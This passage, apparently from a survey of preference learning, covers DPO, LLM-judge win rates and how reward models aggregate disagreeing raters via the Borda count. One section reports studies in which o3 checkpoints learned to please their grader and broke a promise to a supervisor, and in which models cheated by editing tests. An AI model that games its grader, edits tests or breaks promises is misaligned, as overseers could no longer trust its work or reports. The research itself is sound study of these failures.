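A recent trial shows that the starting model can reverse the ranking of the methods. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer prompts from HH-RLHF for either adults or children. DPO used pairs in which GPT-5.1's answer was preferred to the model's own. "Direct reward" training used reinforcement learning to maximise the average of another model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. PARED, the paper's own method, repeatedly refits a simple reward that distinguishes GPT-5.1's answers from the policy's latest ones.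 The table gives win rates against the original model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting after fine-tuning on GPT-5.1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

DPO did far worse than direct reward training when both started from the original model, but much better when both started from the fine-tuned model. One likely reason is that GPT-5.1's answers were unlike what the original model tended to write, whereas fine-tuning had already made such answers probable. This would agree with Xu and colleagues' result on safe responses. Direct reward training lowered the fine-tuned model's win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%. Over-optimisation could produce that drop, but Wiliński and colleagues report results only from the end of training, which don't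 show whether the win rate rose first.

This trial took only its prompts from HH-RLHF and used no human choices in training. The DPO pairs always marked GPT-5.1's answer as better, and the reward came from a model. The result is a reason not to rank the methods from a single starting point, but it does not show which of them better recovers what human raters meant.

### What another model's verdict can show

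Several of these results use a language model such as GPT-4 as the judge. Their win rates show how often the judge chose one policy's responses over another's. They are evidence about the raters only to the extent that the judge's choices reflect the raters' standard, which depends on the kinds of responses the judge and raters disagree about as well as how often they disagree.

Suppose a judge prefers the new policy's response on 55% of prompts and agrees with the raters on 80% of pairs. If its errors are random, the raters would prefer the new policy about 58% of the time. If every error favours the new policy, perhaps because the judge favours the longer answers that training has produced, the raters would prefer it only 35% of the time. An overall agreement rate cannot distinguish these cases, so a developer would have to ask people to rate a sample of the trained policy's responses,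 where optimisation may have exposed a weakness that the judge shares with the learned objective.

A fall in the win rate is somewhat easier to interpret than a rise. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 was the judge but was not used in training, so the later decline shows that the policies were getting worse by a measure other than their own loss. A rise could reflect real improvement or a bias that the judge shares with the training data. Wiliński and colleagues removed the effect of presentation order by showing each pair in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as ties, but this doesn't correct a bias towards length or a confident tone.

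Benchmarks avoid some of these problems, but a policy that scores better by the developer's standard has not necessarily recovered the raters' standard. Training Tülu 2 on votes from Chatbot Arena lowered its safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's voters tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, DPO may have followed those voters more closely than PPO did, even though its safety score was lower.

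Even human verdicts would only partly show whether a model has recovered the objective its raters intended, because raters who mistake a confident answer for an accurate one will do so again when they judge the trained model. Testing for the intended objective needs a check that the original comparisons lacked, such as an independently known answer.

### Whether training teaches a model to please its grader

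The policy described so far produces whatever scores well, without needing to represent the scoring process. A more capable model might learn what its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, tends to reward, and act on that knowledge. This is another failure of identification, because training cannot easily distinguish such a model from one that does what its developers want. Both behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

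Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such disagreements artificially. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while in the other set these preferences are reversed. Neither set shows a model acting on this information. If the two copies' coding styles shift towards the grader's supposed preference, the grader has more influence than the users.

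The two parties need opposite preferences because, in earlier tests, documents about only one party led the model to assume that others wanted the same thing. A model could then follow the grader's preference only because it inferred that users shared it.

The researchers repeated the procedure for three features of coding style and for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to all documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed in the other two.

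A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
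| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the first condition, so its honesty in the second condition seems to have depended on what it had learned about the grader. The results were similar on a task about falsifying reports.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method by training models to please a known party and then trying to identify that party. They succeeded in most cases, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until the models cheated by editing the tests. On one coding feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the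 figures were 15 and 2.

The o3 run aimed to improve capabilities and did not train on human comparisons alone. The grader in the invented documents was an automated system for scoring code. The experiment therefore cannot show how much human comparisons contributed to the change, or whether preference training by itself would produce it. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to be strongest in settings like coding tasks, which often contain clear signs of what the grader checks, such as a set of tests. Conversations usually contain fewer such signs.

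The evidence also comes from one run of one model family. Some documents may have been more convincing than others, which could bias the measured influence of each party, but this cannot easily explain why that influence changed between versions given the same documents. The experiment raises a possibility worth testing in preference training. A reward model is also a grader, so a policy could learn to seek its approval wherever that matches the raters' standard. As in the experiment, it would then be unclear what the policy will do where the two differ.

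## What a single reward learns from raters who disagree

A policy trained to maximize a reward model's score optimizes whatever that model learned from its raters' choices. In most of the examples so far, the raters shared a standard, even if they applied it badly. But real data sets pool many people's choices, and a reward model gives each response one score, regardless of who judged it. If the raters want different things, training combines their preferences into that score by a rule that nobody chose.

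### How much raters differ

Agreement between raters depends heavily on what they judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The two figures are on different scales, and scores for responses that range from terrible to excellent can correlate closely even if the raters would disagree about every pair of similar quality.

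*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test from Meta, which trains chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged how engaging the replies in each pair were. Meta's reward models predicted a randomly chosen annotator's label 59–62% of the time, barely above the 59% accuracy before training. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71–73%. Accuracy differed little whether the training labels were unanimous or came from one randomly chosen annotator.

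Nie and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on single labels to noise. Stable differences in taste would have the same effect, because no single score can predict the choices of two people who consistently disagree. Training on mixed labels worked well only when tested on the unanimous pairs, where it doesn't matter whose taste the model follows.

Researchers need to ask the same people twice to separate noise from stable differences. Suppose a group splits evenly between A and B. Half of them may always prefer A and the other half B, or everyone may be indifferent and pick at random. Two different raters agree half the time in both cases, but a rater who sees the pair again repeats the choice every time in the first case and only half the time in the second. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* included a retest, in which people repeated 68% of their choices. It has no matching figure for agreement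 between people, because they were judging answers to their own questions.

Opinion surveys give better evidence of systematic differences, because random errors would not correlate with a person's politics. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, grouping people by the party they favoured. The groups answered many questions very similarly but differed on others, such as whether they would consider buying an electric car. Similar answers across parties don't rule out stable differences between people grouped in other ways.

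*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings of each response to open-ended requests and found that reward models' scores tracked human ratings notably less well when the raters disagreed. Some of this decline may be unavoidable, because responses that divide raters usually have middling average ratings, which makes them hard to rank against each other.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement between raters as one case of a more general problem called *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the learner. Hidden context includes who the rater is, the day of the week if it affects their judgment, and the instructions they followed if a developer merges data from projects with different instructions.

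Let $z$ stand for the hidden context and $u(x,y,z)$ for the utility of a response in that context. The rater picks the response with the higher utility and splits ties evenly. The learner sees only the average over contexts:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\Pr_z\big(u(x,y_1,z)>u(x,y_2,z)\big)+\tfrac12\Pr_z\big(u(x,y_1,z)=u(x,y_2,z)\big).$$

Random mistakes fit this framework too, because $z$ can include an error that the rater adds to each utility.

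Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, or use the space for something else. Suppose 80% of the raters come from richer families and value the mention at −1, because it wastes a little of their time, while the other 20% value it at 10. The average utility of mentioning the grant is 1.2, so including it is better than leaving it out. But raters reject the mention 80% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices will score it below the alternative.

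### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

When there are two responses, the fitted reward gives the higher score to the one most raters prefer. With more than two, it ranks them by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating an alternative drawn from the comparison data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to data with hidden context gives $y_1$ a higher score than $y_2$ exactly when $y_1$ has the higher Borda count. They assume a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons that cover every pair equally often, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The proof also requires the loss to have a minimum, which it lacks if one response always wins. Adding a small penalty on large scores ensures that a minimum exists without changing the result.

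The proof starts from the minimum of the loss, where a small change in any one score has no effect. For each response $y$, this condition works out to

$$\sum_{y'}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'}P(y\text{ beats }y').$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted reward predicts for $y$ when $y$ is compared once with every response, and the right side is the actual number. (Both sums count the comparison of $y$ with itself as half a win.) Now suppose $y_1$ has a higher Borda count than $y_2$ but no higher score. Then the fitted reward gives $y_1$ no better a chance than $y_2$ of beating any given response, so it predicts no more total wins for $y_1$ than for $y_2$. But $y_1$ actually wins more, which is a contradiction because each response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins.

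This argument applies whatever makes the choices vary. It also explains why the fitted reward put B first in Xing's example of uneven attention, although most raters preferred A to either rival. In that example, B wins an average of 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues get almost the same percentages from raters who pay full attention but disagree. In their example, A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most raters prefer the option with the higher average, but B still gets the highest score. A developer who saw only the percentages could not tell uneven attention from disagreement.

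Shirali and colleagues relax the condition on how often each pair appears, requiring only that both responses in a comparison come from the same distribution, which need not be uniform. The Borda count then averages over that distribution. If different responses are compared with different sets of alternatives, the theorem no longer applies, because a response could win often just by being compared with weak ones.

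They also extended the result to DPO. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, the minimum of the DPO loss satisfies the same condition, with the implicit reward in place of $r$, so the implicit reward also ranks responses by Borda count. A response with a high Borda count can still be rare, because the implicit reward depends on the response's probability relative to the reference model.

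### When the compromise wins

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference from average utility with three equal-sized groups of raters who compare summaries. The first group strongly prefers long summaries, the second strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
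| Utility to the first group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to the second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to the third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest win rate. When raters compare it with the long summary, the first group chooses it only 5% of the time and the other two groups each choose it 73% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. The first group's preference is three times as strong as either of the others, but it moves that group's choices only 45 percentage points from an even split, while the weaker preferences each move choices 23 points the other way. The two weaker preferences slightly outweigh the strong one because a choice rate can move at most 50 points from an even split, however strong the preference.

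The effect on the trained policy depends on β. The fitted reward for the medium summary is only 0.013 higher than for the others. With β at 1 and a reference policy that gives all three summaries equally often, the trained policy gives the medium summary 33.6% of the time, and the policy best for average utility gives it 26.4% of the time. With β at 0.01, the trained policy gives the medium summary 64% of the time, while the policy best for average utility almost never does.

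The result also depends on how reliably raters choose the summary they value more. If κ were 0.5 instead of 1, the medium summary would win 47.6% of its comparisons and come last, as it does by average utility. If κ were very large, it would win two thirds of them. More reliable choices would therefore make the reversal worse here, even with the same utilities.

A developer could not tell from the model's fit that the raters disagree. The short and long summaries each beat the other half the time, and the medium one beats both 50.3% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry reward reproduces the data perfectly. In these data, the three groups are indistinguishable from a single group that hardly cares about length. Shirali and colleagues prove that mixing raters with different utilities usually breaks the Bradley–Terry model, but the misfit can be tiny. In their example, one rater values three responses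 at 1, 2 and 3, and another values them at 1, 2 and 4. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around the loop of three comparisons would sum to zero, and here they miss it by only 0.03. The close fit that Xing found for the votes on Chatbot Arena is therefore weak evidence that the voters agreed.

Shirali and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three groups whose favourites lay ten steps apart. DPO favoured responses near the middle group's favourite, while the best policy for average utility favoured responses near the outer groups' favourites. In a larger test, they relabelled HH-RLHF with simulated raters who liked long, short or medium-length text, and trained Llama-3-8B on the labels. An explicit reward matched average utility's ranking on 89.6% of held-out pairs, but DPO's implicit reward matched it on only 67.4%. In theory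 both should follow the Borda count, so disagreement among raters can't by itself explain the gap. Part of it may arise because implicit rewards generalise less well, a problem Razin and colleagues studied.

A single reward can also reflect the majority's preference instead of a compromise. In another of their examples, 90% of raters value one response at 1 and another at 0.5, but the remaining 10% find the first offensive and value it at −10. The first response has an average utility of −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the second, yet it wins 56% of comparisons. The fitted reward ranks it higher because the minority can vote against it only once per comparison, however much they dislike it.

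### How the choice of comparisons can pick the winner

Average utility is a property of the raters and the responses. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives each response meets, and the developer decides that. Shirali and colleagues show the effect with two equally large groups and three responses:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the first group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to the second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
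| Average utility | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

B has the highest average utility and narrowly beats A, winning 50.2% of comparisons. But A beats C 57% of the time, while B beats C only 52% of the time. The second group slightly prefers C to A but still chooses A in 27% of comparisons, whereas the first group much prefers C to B and chooses B in only 5%.

Each comparison with C therefore helps A, so A's Borda count rises relative to B's as C appears more often. If A and B share the remaining responses equally, B ranks first when C makes up 2% of the responses in the data, and A ranks first when C makes up 4%. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, the data cover every pair, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change either ranking. The developer could cause this change just by generating the responses with a model that writes C slightly more often.

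The Pew question about electric cars shows the same sensitivity in real opinions. The survey asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Of these, 45% leaned Republican, 48% leaned Democratic and 7% leaned neither way or didn't say. Shirali and colleagues estimated each group's utility for an answer from the share of the group that chose it, then worked out how the answers would fare in pairwise comparisons.

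When all alternatives were equally common, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Republicans ranked it first, and people who leaned neither way ranked it second. Moving 20% of the probability from some alternatives to others changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

Across the 1,519 questions, changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the probability between alternatives was enough to alter the ranking. The Borda count and average utility agreed on most questions, probably because the groups often gave similar answers.

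This analysis infers utilities from how many people chose each answer, not from how strongly they felt. If 90% of a group choose one answer and 10% another, the method gives the first a utility 2.2 higher, whether or not anyone felt strongly. Someone who takes utility to mean strength of feeling could therefore reject the claim that "not at all likely" is the best answer on average. The dependence on the mix of alternatives is a safer conclusion, because a developer could observe it directly by collecting the same raters' choices with a different mix.

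### The incentive to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward insincere votes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters whose choices train a reward model have the same incentive to answer insincerely. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. If everyone answers honestly, A beats B 60% of the time and both always beat C. A wins 80% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so A gets the highest score.

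The 40% who favour B can move it into first place by pretending to prefer C to A. A then beats C only 60% of the time, so A's average win rate falls to 60% and B ranks first with 70%. These raters don't have to lie about their favourite or about the comparison they care about, A against B. A now beats both rivals 60% of the time and B nearly always beats C, much as in the data from the inattentive raters and the raters who disagreed. Strategic voting is therefore a third explanation for this pattern.

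To do this in practice, raters need to care about the trained model's behaviour and to know which responses are close rivals. Enough of them must also do it, since one person's choices have little effect on a large data set. Paid contractors who judge answers to strangers' questions rarely meet these conditions. An organised group of users could meet them, for instance if a company trains on its customers' votes and the group wants the model to speak well of a politician.

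Replacing the Borda count would not remove the problem altogether. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, states that any rule for choosing one winner from three or more options is open to strategic voting, unless one voter always decides or the rule excludes some options in advance. (It covers rules that leave nothing to chance.)

### Learning a spread of scores

A developer who can't observe the hidden context may still want to know where it matters. For this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and predicts choices as if each score were an independent draw from a normal distribution:

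$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents variation between contexts, so it does not shrink to zero as the data grow.

The first test of the method used simulated responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is either zero or twice its number, depending on a hidden coin flip. Average utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the Borda count drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because responses above 0.8 lose to nearly everything half the time. An ordinary fitted reward followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. The new method correctly estimated a wide spread of utilities for responses above 0.8.

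The main test used HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Merging the two sets did not at first create hidden context, because most harmlessness comparisons came from prompts that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the reward model could predict from the prompt which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original rater, it agreed with that rater 63% of the time.

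They then trained Llama-2-7B on the labels and tested it on 187 *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak came with one safe and one harmful response. A cautious version of the method ranked responses by the score at the bottom 1% of their range instead of the mean score.

| Type of reward | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
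|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Models that also estimated the spread of each response's score did slightly worse than this ordinary model when responses were ranked by their mean. Ranking responses by their 1st percentile instead improved the results. For example, a response with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2 has a 1st percentile of −3.7, so it ranks below a response with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, whose 1st percentile is −0.7. This ranking moves harmful but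 helpful answers down because they tend to have a wide spread, scoring high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness.

Caution suits this test because a harmful answer is a bad result even if it is also helpful. Raters also disagree about mentioning the Pell Grant, but caution would not help there, because the mention's bottom-1% score would reflect the richer majority's mild annoyance and leave out the large benefit to the minority. The method can flag both cases as contested, but the developer still has to decide what to do about each.

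Siththaranjan and colleagues also compute the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. In the version with a mean and spread, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the mixing. But the shares can't be compared across versions. The version with ten score levels gave 0.41 for the mixture and 0.53 for harmlessness alone, the same value the first version gave for the mixture. A developer with a single data set would have nothing to compare the share with, and could not tell from it whether raters held different standards or made more mistakes.

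### The case for the Borda count

For many data sets, the Borda count and average utility rank responses identically. They do so if all raters share the same utilities and follow the Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the rankings also agree when raters differ, provided that no response is more divisive than any other. In their theorem, a rater's utility for a response is the average utility for that response plus a personal deviation. These deviations must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, and arbitrarily small differences between two deviations must be possible. Under these conditions, the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility, but the theorem doesn't cover a choice between a controversial response and a bland one.

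When Borda count and average utility disagree, average utility is not always the better guide. If raters choose without error, a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in their rankings. A response that someone ranks above 90% of the alternatives gets 0.9 from that person, however strongly they like it, so every rater has the same influence. Under average utility, a person whose feelings are ten times as strong has ten times the influence, and the developer needs some way to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, even though ignoring the strength of preferences, as Borda count does, harms the low-income students in their example.

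The medium-length summary gives every group a utility of 1, whereas the long summary gives one group 4 and the other two nothing. A developer who wants every group to get something could reasonably choose the medium one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues deliberately made the Borda count the objective of IPO.

Comparisons also don't provide enough information to apply most of the obvious alternatives to the Borda count. Many voting rules give each option points according to its place in a voter's ranking. Suppose one rater ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A. A rule that counts only first places would give A no points in the first case and one in the second, so it can't be applied to the comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda count and its rescaled versions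 are the only rules of this kind that can be computed from the proportions of wins.

The argument from fairness is weaker if the developer can change the outcome without consulting any rater, even when all raters have equal influence. In preference training, the developer generates the alternatives, and a small change in how often one of them appears can decide the winner. An election avoids this problem because the candidates are fixed before anyone votes and each voter ranks all of them.

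Copeland's rule avoids part of this difficulty. It ranks each response by the number of alternatives it beats by a majority, minus the number that beat it. A developer can apply the rule to a model that predicts the winner of each pair. The ranking then doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, though adding or removing a response can still change it. In the example where the choice between A and B depended on the share of C, Copeland's rule always picks B, which has the highest average utility. Among the summaries, it picks the medium one, as the Borda count does.

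## What anonymous comparisons hide and what further information reveals

The Borda count and Copeland's rule both use how often one response beats another. Average utility also depends on how strongly each rater feels, which can't be determined from these rates alone. Suppose 70% of a population prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B by 5. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model with a κ of 1, the first group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the second group 0.7% of the time, so A wins about 51.4% of comparisons. In a second population, everyone prefers A by about 0.055, and A again wins 51.4%. Average utility is higher for B by 0.8 in the first population and for A by 0.055 in the second. If the data don't show who made each choice, comparisons between A and B can't distinguish the two populations, however many are collected.

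### How general the problem is

Shirali and colleagues proved that this failure is general. Under their assumptions, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons is guaranteed to rank responses by average utility more reliably than a random guess. They assume at least two responses, at least two types of rater and a continuous link function. They also assume that the number of comparisons a method needs may depend on the average utilities but not on how individual raters differ.

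One of the paper's proofs increases the share of indifferent raters in a population while keeping the average preference the same. If everyone prefers B by 0.8, B wins 69% of comparisons. If one rater in 100 prefers B by 80 and the rest are indifferent, the average is still 0.8, but B wins only 50.5%. With one rater in 10,000 and a gap of 8,000, B wins 50.005%. As the share of indifferent raters grows, a sample of any fixed size eventually looks like coin flips, and so does a sample from the mirror-image population that favours A.

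The proof works only if utility gaps can be arbitrarily large. If a developer assumes that no rater's gap exceeds 5, average utility must favour A whenever A wins more than about 63% of comparisons. This threshold comes from a population in which 74% prefer A by 1.76 and 26% prefer B by 5, so the average gap is zero. When A wins between 37% and 63% of comparisons, the average could favour either response.

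### A second label from the same rater

Asking each rater for a second judgment preserves most of their anonymity, since the developer only has to know that two labels came from the same person. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows what can be learned when each rater judges the same pair twice. The rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which raters disagree with themselves, equals twice the variance, across raters, of the probability of choosing A. This difference is zero if all raters have the same probability, however random their choices.

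The second label separates the two populations above, but it still doesn't determine average utility, as a third population shows:

| Population | A wins | Same rater repeats the choice | Average utility favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 5 | 51.4% | 72% | B by 0.8 |
| Everyone prefers A by 0.055 | 51.4% | 50% | A by 0.055 |
| Half prefer A by 1.7, half prefer B by 1.5 | 51.4% | 72% | A by 0.1 |

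Shirali and colleagues use the second label to correct DPO approximately. Let $h$ be the policy's gap in implicit reward between two responses, and $V$ the variance of the raters' utility gaps. Their corrected loss replaces DPO's predicted preference $\sigma(h)$ with

$$\sigma(h)+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V,$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of σ and α sets the strength of the correction. An α of 0 gives ordinary DPO, and the theory suggests 1. When $h$ is positive, the added term is negative, because disagreement pulls choice rates towards an even split. The policy therefore needs a larger average gap to explain the same choice rate.

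To estimate $V$, they train a second model on pairs of comparisons by the same rater, possibly on different prompts. The model predicts the joint probability of the two choices, and from this they calculate how much choice probabilities vary between raters. They also prove that no method that minimises an average loss over single anonymous comparisons can estimate $V$ consistently.

In their simulation with responses arranged in a circle, setting α to 1 moved the policy from responses near the middle group's favourite to those near the outer groups' favourites, which have the highest average utility. Larger values of α strengthened the effect.

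The correction is a Taylor approximation around the average gap, so it can fail when a minority feels very strongly. The first and third populations in the table have the same choice and repeat rates, so the correction treats them alike for this pair. Starting from the reference policy, it arrives at a gap of about 0.1 in A's favour for both, which is correct only for the third.

Repeated labels also can't show whether raters were forced to choose when they had no preference. If raters split evenly, they may hold opposite views, choose at random between options they weakly distinguish, or have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues proved that letting raters abstain reveals how many have no preference, and that a developer needs both repeats and abstentions to separate all three cases. In simulations with 512 anonymous labels for each comparison, adding up to 64 repeats and 64 labels with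 an abstain option was enough to tell the cases apart reliably. At the separation used in that simulation, their formal guarantee requires far more data, about 9,000 repeats of a single comparison for 95% confidence. The method also assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given their preference. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it, random choices will look like stable disagreement.

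### A label from every type of rater

Suppose the developer can sort raters into a few equally common types and gets a label from each type on every item. Shirali and colleagues found a direct loss that leads to the best policy for average utility in this setting. If all $n$ types agree on an item, the loss is $-\log\sigma(nh)$, where $h$ is the implicit reward gap in favour of the response they chose. If they disagree, the loss is zero.

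This works because the probability that several independent raters all choose A is the product of their individual probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous vote is for A and not B are therefore

$$\frac{\prod_i \sigma(\Delta_i)}{\prod_i \sigma(-\Delta_i)}=\exp\Big(\sum_i\Delta_i\Big),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is type $i$'s utility gap between A and B. The log-odds are $n$ times the average gap. In the earlier example of three groups who prefer summaries of different lengths, the medium summary narrowly beats the long one in anonymous comparisons. All three groups agree on only 9.4% of comparisons between the two, but they choose the long summary in 73% of those, which matches its higher average utility.

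Discarding the comparisons on which types of rater disagree can leave little data. If the population at the start of this section consists of ten types, seven preferring A by 1 and three preferring B by 5, all ten agree on about one comparison in 10,000.

Shirali and colleagues proved that no better loss of this kind exists when there are more than three types and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Any loss that depends on an item only through the trained and reference policies, and reliably leads to the best policy, must ignore every item with a split vote. A policy stores one gap per pair, and training must bring it to the average of the types' gaps. But types with very different average gaps can produce the same split vote. The loss has its minimum in the right place for all of them only if the split votes' contributions to the gradient always cancel. With more than three types, that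 requires each contribution to be zero.

In a test on HH-RLHF with simulated raters, the loss raised agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for an explicit reward and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The researchers redrew votes from the three simulated rater types on each pair until all three agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. A project with human raters could rarely do this, so the result leaves out most of the data loss that comes from using only unanimous pairs.

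### Separate reward models

A developer can use the split votes by fitting a separate reward model to each type's choices. Within a type, everyone has the same utilities, so the Bradley–Terry model fits and every comparison helps. The developer then averages the fitted rewards, uses the average to relabel the comparisons, and trains on them with DPO. The theorem doesn't apply, because the separate models estimate each type's gap before the developer averages them. In the first population, they would recover a gap of 1 for one group and −5 for the other, for a weighted average of −0.8.

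Shirali and colleagues point out that this requires training and storing a model for every type. It also requires enough comparisons from each type, and strong preferences are the hardest to measure. A rater who prefers B by 5 chooses A only once in about 150 comparisons, so there is a 51% chance that the rater never chooses A in a hundred comparisons. If that happens, the comparisons set no upper limit on the utility gap, and whether average utility favours A or B depends on the size of that gap.

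Averaging also assumes that all types have the same κ. If two types have the same utilities but one chooses twice as consistently (has twice the κ), that type's fitted rewards are twice as large and count twice as much in the average.

### Choosing among three responses

If the developer doesn't know the types, asking for a different kind of choice can help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider raters who each give only one judgment. They assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that differ between raters. They aim to recover how these weights are distributed across the population.

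Anonymous pairwise comparisons can't show how strongly raters disagree. If half the raters like length and the other half dislike it equally strongly, every pair splits evenly, whether their feelings are strong or weak. A choice among three responses separates these cases. Suppose a long, a medium and a short response have utilities of 3, 0 and −3 for one half and the reverse for the other. The long and short responses then each win 47.6% of the time, and the medium one wins 4.7%. If the utilities are 1, 0 and −1, the medium response wins 24.5% of the time, and if nobody cares about length, it wins a third of the time.

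Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. One choice from each of infinitely many raters identifies the distribution of raters' weights if each choice has at least three options, the features vary enough, including around zero, and the weights are independent of the responses raters see. The distribution also can't have extremely heavy tails. The guarantee fails if raters care about something missing from the features, or if people with particular tastes choose which prompts to judge.

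In the pairwise example, comparisons hide the spread of preferences but not their average, which is zero throughout. Under the same assumptions, ordinary comparisons already reveal average utility if they include very similar responses. For small gaps σ is almost a straight line, so strong preferences count in proportion to their strength. Suppose A and B in the first population differ in a single feature, and raters instead compare two responses that differ by a tenth as much. The gaps shrink to 0.1 and 0.5, and the response on A's side wins 48.1% of the time, so most comparisons now favor the response with higher average utility. This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' theorem, which assumes nothing about how utility depends on features. In practice, raters may not notice differences this small, and it takes thousands of comparisons to distinguish 48.1% from an even split.

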